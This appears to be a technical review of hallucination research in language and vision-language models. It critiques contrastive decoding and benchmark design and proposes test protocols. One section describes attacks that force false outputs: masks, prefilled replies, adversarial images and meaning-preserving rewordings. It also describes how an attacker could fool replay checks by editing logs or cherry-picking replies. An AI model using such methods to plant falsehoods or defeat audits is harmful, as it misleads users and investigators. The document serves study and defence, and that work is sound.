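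Researchers usually judge these methods on two benchmarks. One is POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is in the image. The rest name an absent object, chosen at random, from objects common in the dataset (the "popular" setting), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image (the "adversarial" setting). On one adversarial set, visual contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of the model InstructBLIP from 70.6 to 75.1 percent.

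CHAIR scores captions that the model writes freely. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If ten captions mention 40 objects in total, and four of those objects, spread across three captions, are not in the pictures, CHAIR-I is 10 percent and CHAIR-S is 30 percent. The benchmark covers only 80 kinds of object, and a model can improve its score by writing shorter captions that leave out real objects.

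### A shift towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding improved POPE scores without reducing hallucination. When given only the noisy pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" more often rather than reporting extra objects. Subtracting those scores therefore pushed the normal run towards "yes", whatever the picture showed.

That push raises accuracy if the model was saying "yes" too rarely. Yin and colleagues report the accuracy and the overall share of "yes" answers. Because half the objects are present, we can use these two figures to calculate how often the model said "yes" for present objects and for absent ones. For absent objects, that percentage is the share of "yes" answers minus the accuracy, plus 50.

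| Test and method | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images, random objects: greedy | 87.1% | 76% | 2% |
| Same, visual contrast | 88.6% | 85% | 8% |
| Same, near-ties changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 84% | 5% |
| GQA images, adversarial objects: greedy | 80.9% | 85% | 23% |
| Same, visual contrast | 78.0% | 91% | 35% |

On the COCO images, visual contrast raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the model also answered "yes" about nearly four times as many absent objects. Accuracy rose because the model gained more correct "yes" answers than it lost correct "no" answers. On the GQA images, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the same shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy, and object hallucinations again became more common.

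The third row is a sham treatment that Yin and colleagues designed. It changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a set amount τ. If those two words hold all the probability, this is equivalent under greedy decoding to adding a constant logit bias of ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) to "yes". The sham treatment beat visual contrast on this test, even though it uses no second run and so has no information about what a noisy picture would change. A written request to answer "yes" if possible also raised this model's accuracy, to 87.6 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the request raised accuracy from 86.7 to 90.2 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for visual contrast.

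The researchers then looked at sampling, which some of the original papers had used as their baseline. In one example, the model is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. It assigns a probability of 91.2 percent to "no" and 8.8 percent to "yes", so plain sampling gives the wrong answer nearly one time in eleven. The cut-off removes "yes" because its probability is just below a tenth of that of "no", and this eliminates the error without any contrast against the weakened run.

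In Yin and colleagues' nine comparisons on GQA images, with three models and three kinds of absent object, visual contrast raised accuracy under sampling by an average of 2.0 points and the cut-off alone raised it by 1.4. The cut-off therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain, somewhat less than the paper's conclusion that it accounts for nearly all of it. The push towards "yes" may explain some of the rest, since several of these models had been answering "yes" less than half the time.

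### Whether the correction follows the hallucination

A method that suppresses hallucinations has to treat false answers differently from true ones. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether contrastive decoding does this, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions. For every question the model answered with "yes", they measured how far the contrast moved its log-odds towards or away from that answer.

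The tests covered visual contrast and two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding weakens the model by adding a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding weakens it by removing most image tokens and keeping those that seem least important. The table shows the average shift in the log-odds of "yes". The AUROC measures how well the size of the shift away from "yes" separates false answers from true ones, and 0.5 is chance.

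| Weakened run | AUROC | Shift on false "yes" answers | Shift on true "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Least important image tokens | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

Visual contrast pushed 96.5 percent of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes", and pushed the true ones by nearly the same amount. The misleading instruction moved false answers in the right direction, but by an average of only 0.17, while the median answer needed a shift of 3.16 to change.

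The weakened run retained too much information about whether the object was present. A probe could detect the object's presence from the model's internal vectors, and it still worked well when the image was noisy or the instruction misleading. Information about the object that both runs share largely cancels in the subtraction. To check that their test could have found an effect, the researchers added an artificial correction that did target false answers. The test could detect it at a ninth or less of the size of the real shifts.

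They also replaced the contrast with a single added constant, the same for every question. The best constant gave 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

The conclusion about self-introspective decoding is less certain. Its AUROC of 0.691 is well above chance, and it shifted true answers towards "yes" about twice as much as false ones. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was false explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the shift. That share is small partly because only 7 percent of the "yes" answers were false. Combining the method with a constant bias towards "no" might separate some of the errors from the true answers,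 but they did not test this.

### Captions, greedy decoding and noise

A yes-or-no benchmark can exaggerate the importance of a threshold, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 pictures. The table shows CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
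| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

With 500 captions, chance could explain a difference of two or three points between any two rows. Still, greedy decoding had the lowest rate on all three models, and on the two newer ones the cut-off did better alone than with either contrast added. Yin and colleagues also found that both contrasts raised the CHAIR-S score from 21.6 to about 25 percent when they used greedy decoding as the baseline.

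Next, the researchers replaced LLaVA's contrastive correction with random noise of about the same size and kept the cut-off. CHAIR-S was 51.4 percent with noise in place of visual contrast, lower than the 57.2 percent with the real correction. With noise in place of self-introspective decoding, it was 51.5 percent, almost the same as the 51.8 percent with the real one. Random noise contains no information about the picture, so the correction's content did not produce the gain.

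Bendre and colleagues also report that the contrast usually raised the scores of hallucinated objects instead of lowering them. That alone proves little, because only differences between scores matter, so the hallucinated objects need to be compared with real ones. In all three models, visual contrast raised the scores of hallucinated objects more than those of real objects on average, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Self-introspective decoding raised the scores of real objects more in all three, so it may carry a weak signal, but its captions were no better than those from greedy decoding.

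*Mask What Matters* (February 2026) proposes a visual contrast aligned with the objects in the picture. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (April 2026) aims to keep the text version of contrastive decoding from making answers worse. *CONCOR* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark for judging visual contrastive decoding by more than its final output.

### How far the criticism reaches text

Yin, Bendre and their colleagues tested only models that read images, and the analysis of individual layers covers one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. Whether their explanations apply to a method for text-only models depends on the method's baseline and on which answers score well on its test.

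The point about sampling clearly applies to some text methods. *Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) adapts visual contrast to text. In the weakened run, it replaces a randomly chosen 70 percent of the prompt's tokens with a meaningless marker. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Greedy | Greedy with Delta | Sampling | Sampling with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
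| TriviaQA | 48.3 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.9 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 41.3 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 46.2 |

On the first two tests, Delta improved sampling but not greedy decoding. Sampling with Delta was still worse than greedy decoding without it, so an operator who uses sampling could gain more by switching to greedy decoding than by adding Delta.

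The gain on SQuAD 2.0 persists under greedy decoding, but it resembles the shift towards "yes". Delta raised accuracy on questions without an answer from 23.6 to 38.2 percent and lowered it slightly, from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, on questions with one. The model abstained more often, as it would with a positive bias on abstention tokens. Huang and Chen didn't compare Delta with such a bias. The same doubt applies to the TruthfulQA results for DoLa and DeCoRe, because their joint scores rose or fell with how often the models answered.

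Neither explanation accounts for the results of context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for both the baseline and the contrast, and their method has no cut-off. The planted name is different in each document, so no constant bias could favour the right one every time, and the contrast must have carried information about the particular document. Text methods have an advantage here because removing a document removes all the information in it, whereas a noisy picture still shows much of the original.

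Shi and colleagues used sampling as the baseline for their summaries, so part of that gain could have come from choosing tokens less randomly. But when Gema and colleagues repeated the comparison on XSum with greedy decoding as the baseline, context-aware decoding still raised Llama-3-8B's factual consistency score from 47.6 to 67.2.

The evidence is weaker for questions that a model must answer from memory, where there is no document to remove. DeCoRe hardly changed scores on these questions, and Delta slightly lowered accuracy on two such tests. LayerCake's ten-point gain on TriviaQA is the main exception. Wu, Zhu and colleagues measured it against greedy decoding, so the cut-off cannot explain it. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the weaker run would show whether the gain came from choosing punctuation and meaningful words.

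## Forcing false statements on purpose

How far an attacker can lower a model's factual accuracy depends on what the attacker controls.

| Attacker | What they can change | What they can do to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who runs the model | Any token, logit or attention weight | Produce any sentence |
| Customer of a hosted model | The prompt and the settings the interface offers | Force some errors |
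| Outsider | A question, a document or an image | Make errors more likely |

An operator can force a model to write a particular sentence by masking all but one token at each step. Any model would write the same sentence under that mask, so the sentence alone is not evidence of what the model would have written without the mask.

A customer has fewer options, partly because many newer hosted models don't accept a logit bias. Some interfaces let the customer write the first words of the model's reply, but *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) notes that most closed-source models don't allow this. A schema can also force errors. For example, required fields made GPT-5.5 describe reactions it had no evidence for. The simplest method, which needs no special settings, is to ask for a false statement in the prompt and publish only the reply.

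An outside attacker can't change a model's decoding. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can compute a model's gradients, those who can see its token probabilities and those who see only its replies. All of them change only the question, so more access helps them find a wording that causes a hallucination but doesn't let them dictate the answer.

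### What follows a false opening

An attacker may need to force only the first few words, because they influence everything after them. The model may then support the false opening, retract it or ignore it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described the first of these outcomes in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked yes-or-no questions that the models could not work out in a single step, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 began 96 percent of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98 percent that way. When that first word was wrong, the models invented a justification for it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its false justifications when shown them separately,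 and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the letter of an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, rather than letting them choose their own first word, and had them write the explanation. Most of the hallucinated explanations contained false claims about the world, while fewer misrepresented the question.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) found that three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rarely retracted their wrong answers. They collected wrong answers that each model had given and could recognize as wrong when asked separately, such as Hillary Clinton for a politician born in New York City. They then put the wrong answer at the start of the reply and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 15 percent on the other. The other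 two models retracted between 1.5 and 13 percent.

Yang and Jia also trained a probe on true and false answers to unrelated questions. Its score predicted whether the models would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When they shifted the models' internal vectors towards "false" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers, right or wrong. Shifting the vectors towards "true" nearly eliminated retractions. An operator with access to the network's internals could therefore force an error and make the model less likely to retract it.

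Tsui tested whether it matters who appears to have made the error. In one condition, the error was in the user's message, and in the other, the same error was at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 28 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second, its blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent on average, so forcing a token can also help a model recover. Words like "Wait" are rare in ordinary training examples, but examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens of them.

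These were mostly errors the models could fix. When Tsui put errors that models had made naturally into a user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them. The blind spot therefore explains only a small part of ordinary hallucination.

Recovery also depends on how hard the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

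| Problems | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The GSM8K errors were altered numbers or operators, while the others were false statements in words, so the kind of error might have explained the trend. Jia and Mu tested this by swapping the two kinds. False statements in words spoiled only 6.5 percent of GSM8K answers, while altered numbers spoiled 64.5 percent of answers to the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, so difficulty was the larger factor.

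On GSM8K, the model rarely pointed out the error. In about 94 percent of cases, it reached the right answer without retracting the false step.

Models trained to reason recover more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted invented mathematical facts, wrong steps and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of eight attempts. Larger models did better, and early insertions did more damage. Irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the reasoning more than 200 percent longer. The test used only problems that all nine models could normally solve, and Jia and Mu's results suggest recovery would be less common on harder ones.

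A model can retract a forced false statement only if the operator lets it keep writing. The operator can end the reply immediately after the statement, so the lack of a retraction is no better evidence about the model than the statement itself.

### Altering an image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, attacked models that describe pictures. They altered a picture slightly so that the model concentrated its attention on an uninformative token in its own reply, such as a comma. Later words depended less on the picture as a result. The attacker needs full access to an open model to prepare the picture, but can then send the picture to a different model.

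GPT-4 judged which sentences of each description were hallucinated. The table compares the attack with random noise of the same strength. Each column shows the worst result from three strengths.

| Model | Original picture | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

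More than half of the sentences were already hallucinated before the attack, which raised that share by 5 to 6.5 percentage points. For MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, random noise produced most of the increase, so the attack on attention accounts for only 1 or 2 points.

The largest increase came from showing Shikra pictures prepared on LLaVA-1.5, which raised its share of hallucinated sentences by 10.9 points and its share of hallucinated words by 12.7 points. Pictures prepared on InstructBLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models from 2024.

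Methods for reducing hallucination did not stop the attack. With visual contrastive decoding, which compares the picture with a noisy copy, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 51.4 percent of sentences on the original pictures and in up to 62.4 percent on the altered ones. The attack removed most of the benefit this method had shown on ordinary pictures.

### Rewording a question

Liang and colleagues searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a wrong answer more likely. For example, "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" could become "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" They used 347 MMLU questions for which every target model had rated the correct option most likely. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong option followed by a hallucinated explanation.

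| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

These percentages look much larger than those for the image attack, but 30 attempts give a model many chances to fail. If every question had the same chance of failure on each attempt, the first row would correspond to failure rates of about 2 percent before rewording and 5 percent after. That increase of 3 points per reply is no larger than the typical effect of the altered images. (The two attacks used different tasks and measures, so this compares only their rough size.)

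Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. Another language model checked that the meaning stayed the same, and the reported error rate of zero relies on those checks. When two people reviewed a sample, one agreed with 77 percent of the rewordings the model had approved and the other with 68 percent.

Sharma and colleagues applied the idea to questions about a supplied passage. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini's answers were faithful to the passage before and after an attack that needed only the model's replies.

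| Passages | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 100% | 76% |
| Financial documents | 94% | 72% |
| Deliberately false passages | 72% | 22% |

The 50-point drop in the last row is hard to interpret as an increase in false statements. The passages in that row contradict common knowledge, so an answer less faithful to them may be more factual. The drops of 22 and 24 points on the other passages are better evidence of harm.

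Only 11 percent of the replies in successful attacks of this type on commercial models contained unsupported or fabricated content, while 29 percent drew an invalid conclusion from relevant evidence and 23 percent abstained or hedged. An attacker who wants a particular falsehood would gain little from a reply that says the passage lacks the answer.

In *The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), rewording questions from TruthfulQA lowered GPT-4o's share of factual answers from 91.7 percent to between 66.7 and 83.3 percent. All the reported percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so the sample for this comparison may have been very small. *REALISTA*, a later rewording method, also succeeded against large reasoning models that answered in their own words, where earlier realistic attacks had failed.

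### Replaying a suspicious reply

To check whether someone forced a reply, an investigator can replay it. They give the unmodified model the original prompt followed by the reply, and at each position record the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole reply is the product

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

where every term also depends on the prompt. Liang and colleagues use this formula to measure how strongly a rewording favours a wrong answer. The product alone is a poor test for forcing, because any long reply is improbable. A reply of 200 tokens that each had a 70 percent probability has a total probability of about 10^−31. The investigator should therefore look at individual tokens.

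Suppose a reply states that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If "Sydney" had a probability of one in a trillion and every later token was likely, someone probably forced the name and let the model write the rest. If "Sydney" had a probability of 30 percent, ordinary sampling could easily have produced it.

How improbable a token must be to suggest an intervention depends on the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, any token other than the most likely one suggests an intervention, except in near-ties, which small numerical differences between computers can reverse. If the settings cut off improbable tokens, a token below the cut-off should never appear without an intervention. Improbable tokens are harder to judge when the model samples from the full vocabulary, because some appear by chance. If tokens with probabilities below 0.1 percent have a combined probability of 0.5 percent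 at each step, a reply of 1,000 tokens will contain about five of them without any intervention.

A token with a probability of one in a trillion is much stronger evidence. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all the tokens that improbable have a combined probability of at most one in ten million at each step. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would therefore produce such a token in at most one of every 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens. Even a token this improbable may be harmless, such as an opening brace forced by a JSON mask.

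Replay can also expose an attention mask. If an operator hid a document that contained the right answer, a replay with the document visible may show that the false answer was improbable. Replaying the attacker's own input won't expose an altered image or a reworded question, because the model itself produced those token probabilities from that input. To detect these changes, the investigator also needs to rerun the reply with the original image or an ordinary wording of the question and compare the results.

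All of this depends on good records. An operator should keep the full prompt (including any hidden instructions and images), the model version, the reply's token IDs, the temperature, the sampling cut-offs and the random seed. The records should also include every bias, mask, schema and prefilled word. Token IDs matter because a forced word may be split into tokens in an unusual way, which the text alone doesn't reveal.

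If the attacker controls the records, replay proves little. An attacker can leave out an instruction that asked for the falsehood, so that a reply the model wrote on request looks forced. They can also force the reply and later add such an instruction to the records, so that every token looks natural. Or they can run the unmodified model a thousand times and publish the one false reply. That reply would pass a replay check because the model did produce it, but readers would overestimate how often the model makes the error. Logs kept by a hosting company are more reliable if the attacker can't edit them, but an outside investigator usually can't replay a closed model without the company's help.

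Replay also can't detect forcing when the model was likely to make the same error unaided. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. If an operator had forced a fourth wrong date, the model might have given it about the same probability as the other three. A low probability for one false date doesn't show that the model would have told the truth. If it spread its guesses evenly over the year, each date would have a probability of about 0.3 percent, and nearly every answer would still be wrong. To find out how often the model would have answered falsely, the investigator has to run it many times on the same prompt without the intervention and count the false answers.

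## Testing whether an intervention reduced false statements

An intervention can reduce false statements by improving the model's answers or by making it answer fewer questions. Huang uses three quantities to separate these effects. Coverage, C, is the share of questions the model answers, and R is the share of those answers that are wrong. Their product, C × R, is the number of wrong answers per question asked.

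Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions before and after an intervention. The last column shows what would happen if the operator instead threw away 30 of the original answers at random.

| | Before | After | 30 answers dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 27 | 12 | 18 |
| Correct | 63 | 48 | 42 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C × R | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

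The intervention removed 15 wrong answers, but random dropping would already have removed 9. With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after, the reduction splits into two parts:

C₁R₁ − C₂R₂ = (C₁ − C₂)R₁ + C₂(R₁ − R₂)

The first part, 0.09 here, comes from answering fewer questions, and the second, 0.06, comes from making fewer errors in the remaining answers. The intervention also removed 15 correct answers, so it is worth using only if a false statement does more harm than a missing answer. A model that answers nothing has a C × R of zero, the best possible score, even though it is useless.

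Even these totals don't show what happened to individual questions. Two different sets of changes could produce the same table. In the first, 15 correct and 15 wrong answers became abstentions and nothing else changed. In the second, 10 wrong answers became correct and another 10 became abstentions, while 20 correct answers became abstentions and 5 became false. Huang therefore proposes comparing answers question by question and reporting a repair rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, and a harm rate, the share of initially correct answers that don't stay correct. The repair and harm rates are 0 and 24 percent in the first case, and 37 and 40 percent in the second.

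The same accounting changes how to interpret the results of a recent comparison. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods meant to make models more factual. Unlike a bias or a mask, these methods change the model's weights, but scoring them raises the same problem. The table converts the published rates for 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark into counts.

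| Method | Answered | Correct | False | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 34 | 154 | 82% |
| FLAME | 149 | 32 | 117 | 79% |
| FactAlign | 187 | 32 | 155 | 83% |
| KnowRL | 178 | 32 | 146 | 82% |
| FactGRPO | 586 | 52 | 534 | 91% |
| FAITH | 1,000 | 49 | 951 | 95% |

FactGRPO and FAITH look best if only correct answers are counted, but they produced between three and six times as many false answers as the original model. FLAME produced 37 fewer false answers than the original model, but the original model would have produced about 32 fewer if it had answered 39 fewer questions, chosen at random.

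### A test protocol

The tester should first fix the prompt, the output format and the stopping rule, because each can change how often a model answers. Lee's three-condition design showed how much a stopping rule alone can matter. For models that reason before answering, the limit on reasoning matters too. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) capped the reasoning of an open model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy on solvable problems, but on one set of mathematics problems it made the model less likely to abstain when a problem had no solution.

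The next step is to pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones, because a test with only unanswerable questions would reward a model for declining everything. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their pairs by deleting everything before the final question in a mathematics or science problem, which removed the facts needed to answer it. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited passages to introduce defects, such as stating a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60 percent of those it should have answered.

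Scoring each pair as a unit reveals this kind of caution. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a task that an agent should carry out with a version that it shouldn't, and awards a point only if the agent acts on the first and abstains on the second. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p, whatever the task, gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

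If the model receives documents, some of them should be wrong and others should lack the answer. Huang suggests keeping the question the same while varying the document, which might contain a verified update, a plausible false update or too little evidence. The prompt might also tell the model to answer according to the document even if it contradicts the facts. The tester has to decide beforehand which source the model should follow in each case. A method that only makes the model follow documents more closely will then do better on the true updates and worse on the false ones.

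Researchers should choose the strength of an intervention on different data from the data they use to measure its effect. In their trial of speech and translation systems, Borodin and colleagues chose each bias on the same examples they used to report its effect, so they call those results descriptive. In their study of the commit-abstain margin, Nguyen and colleagues collected abstention tokens from one pool of questions, trained their classifier on a second, set its threshold on a held-back part of that pool, and tested it on a third.

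A second benchmark is a harder test because the intervention may help less there. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier improved decisions by 12.2 percentage points on new questions from the three benchmarks it had trained on, but by only 6.9 points on two benchmarks it had never seen. In Hasanov and colleagues' tests with images, the bias that best balanced answering and abstaining also varied by benchmark, from about 1 to 4.

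The final report should give the number of false statements and the number of correct answers lost, with a test of whether chance could explain the difference. Amatya and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. In one of their comparisons, the final training stage of FactGRPO turned 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this close to even would be unsurprising. The net loss was only 4 answers out of 817, although about a tenth of the results had changed.

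General ability should be measured separately. Gema and colleagues tested an earlier method called inference-time intervention, which pushes the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with true answers. The method's designers found that direction using TruthfulQA. The table shows the method's effect on Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Unmodified | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
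| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| Factual consistency of XSum summaries | 47.6 | 34.4 |

On the three tests after the first row, the model answered fewer factual questions correctly and wrote less faithful summaries. A paper that reported only the first row could have presented the method as a large gain in truthfulness.

An evaluation should report how much computation a method uses, because extra computation can itself improve answers. For example, a method that can go back and rewrite a sentence has a chance to correct it that ordinary decoding lacks. Huang recommends disclosing extra calls and generated tokens, reporting the computation used for preparation separately from the computation used to run the method, and comparing methods at the same coverage or response time where possible. For a method that doubles the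 computation, such as contrastive decoding, a fair comparison might be two ordinary runs with a simple rule for choosing between them.

### A control for each intervention

Comparing the modified model with the unmodified one shows that the outputs changed, but not why. Each type of intervention has side effects that could produce the same change, so each needs a different control.

| Intervention | Control | Explanation ruled out if the effect exceeds the control's |
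|---|---|---|
| Bias towards abstention | The same number of answers dropped at random | The model only answered less often |
| Contrastive decoding | A constant bias, tuned on the same data | The method only moved the threshold between two kinds of answer |
| Contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding without the contrast | The method only made sampling less random |
| Masking chosen heads | The same number of random heads, from the same layers | Any damage of that size would have done the same |
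| Masking a passage | An irrelevant passage of the same length in the same place | The gap in readable positions disrupted the model |

Tests of contrastive decoding need two controls, a constant bias and greedy decoding, because each tests a different explanation for an improvement. A constant bias doesn't depend on the question, so if a contrastive method can't beat it, the comparison doesn't show that the method's second run contributes anything. The greedy control matters most when the original comparison used sampling. Visual contrastive decoding did no better than these controls on the two image benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR.

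For masked heads, one random selection is not enough of a control, since it might include an important head or miss them all. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 random selections, each the same size as the group of heads and feed-forward blocks they were testing. Removing the components they had identified as promoting answers lowered the AUROC of the commit-abstain margin by an average of 0.17, while removing random components lowered it by 0.07. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole drop to the chosen components, even though some of it was a general effect of removing components.

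A control classifier, identical except that it was trained on random components, made the right decision 69.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the sign of the margin alone. The original classifier's 12.2-point gain therefore didn't come merely from training a classifier.

Masking a passage requires a control because hiding even meaningless filler can cause errors, as the masked-filler experiment showed. The control can't show whether the model used the hidden passage directly or through later words whose representations already contained information from it.

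With constrained decoding, the tester usually wants to explain an increase in false statements rather than a decrease. The control is the same format with an abstention option added. If the false statements disappear, the lack of that option was causing them, and if they persist, it wasn't the only cause. The prompt must mention the option and the mask must allow it, since a model can't choose a value that the mask forbids and is unlikely to choose one that the prompt never mentions.

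### What the text benchmarks measure

The open-ended form of TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as true, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer. Gema and colleagues recorded how often models did this. Llama-3-8B's responses were 80.7 percent truthful, but it declined to answer 43.9 percent of the questions. If every refusal counted as true, about 65 percent of the answers it gave were true.

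The judge is another source of error. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 predicted human verdicts with 90 to 96 percent accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-4o, with another model, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed.

The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA doesn't need a judge, but the wording of the options has given away answers. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a LessWrong forum post, the designers wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help with grading free text. When researchers later showed models all the options together, a model could often pick the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent accuracy without seeing the question.

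The designers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording in this version also gives away the true answers. A classifier that used only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and negation, picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. Negation helps identify true answers because the correct reply to a misconception is often a denial. A logit bias towards "not" would therefore favour the true answers on this test without adding any knowledge. The paper offers a subset of 476 pairs in which the six features barely separate true answers from false ones.

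HaluEval's labels are easier to guess, because its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. A method that makes a model prefer short answers could therefore seem to detect hallucinations.

RAGTruth measures faithfulness using responses that models wrote from supplied sources, with labels on the parts that the sources don't support. Huang notes that these labels directly test whether a detector can find errors in existing text. To show that an intervention prevents errors, a researcher must generate new responses and check them for errors and for correct statements that the intervention removed. A response that repeats a source's mistake can still pass a faithfulness check, because it agrees with the source.

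Short responses also have an advantage if the score is the share of responses with at least one unsupported statement. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5 percent chance of containing one. About 40 percent of ten-sentence responses would then contain at least one, but only 14 percent of three-sentence responses would, even though the rate per sentence is the same. Reporting unsupported statements per 100 words, along with the number of supported facts, would help show whether the model became more reliable or only wrote less.

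FActScore breaks a long answer into short factual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that are supported. It doesn't check whether the claims are all about the same subject. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combined facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. Each claim was true of one of them, so the paragraph scored 100 percent, but a reader would have thought it described one man. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model could also raise such scores by stating the obvious or repeating its highest-confidence claims.

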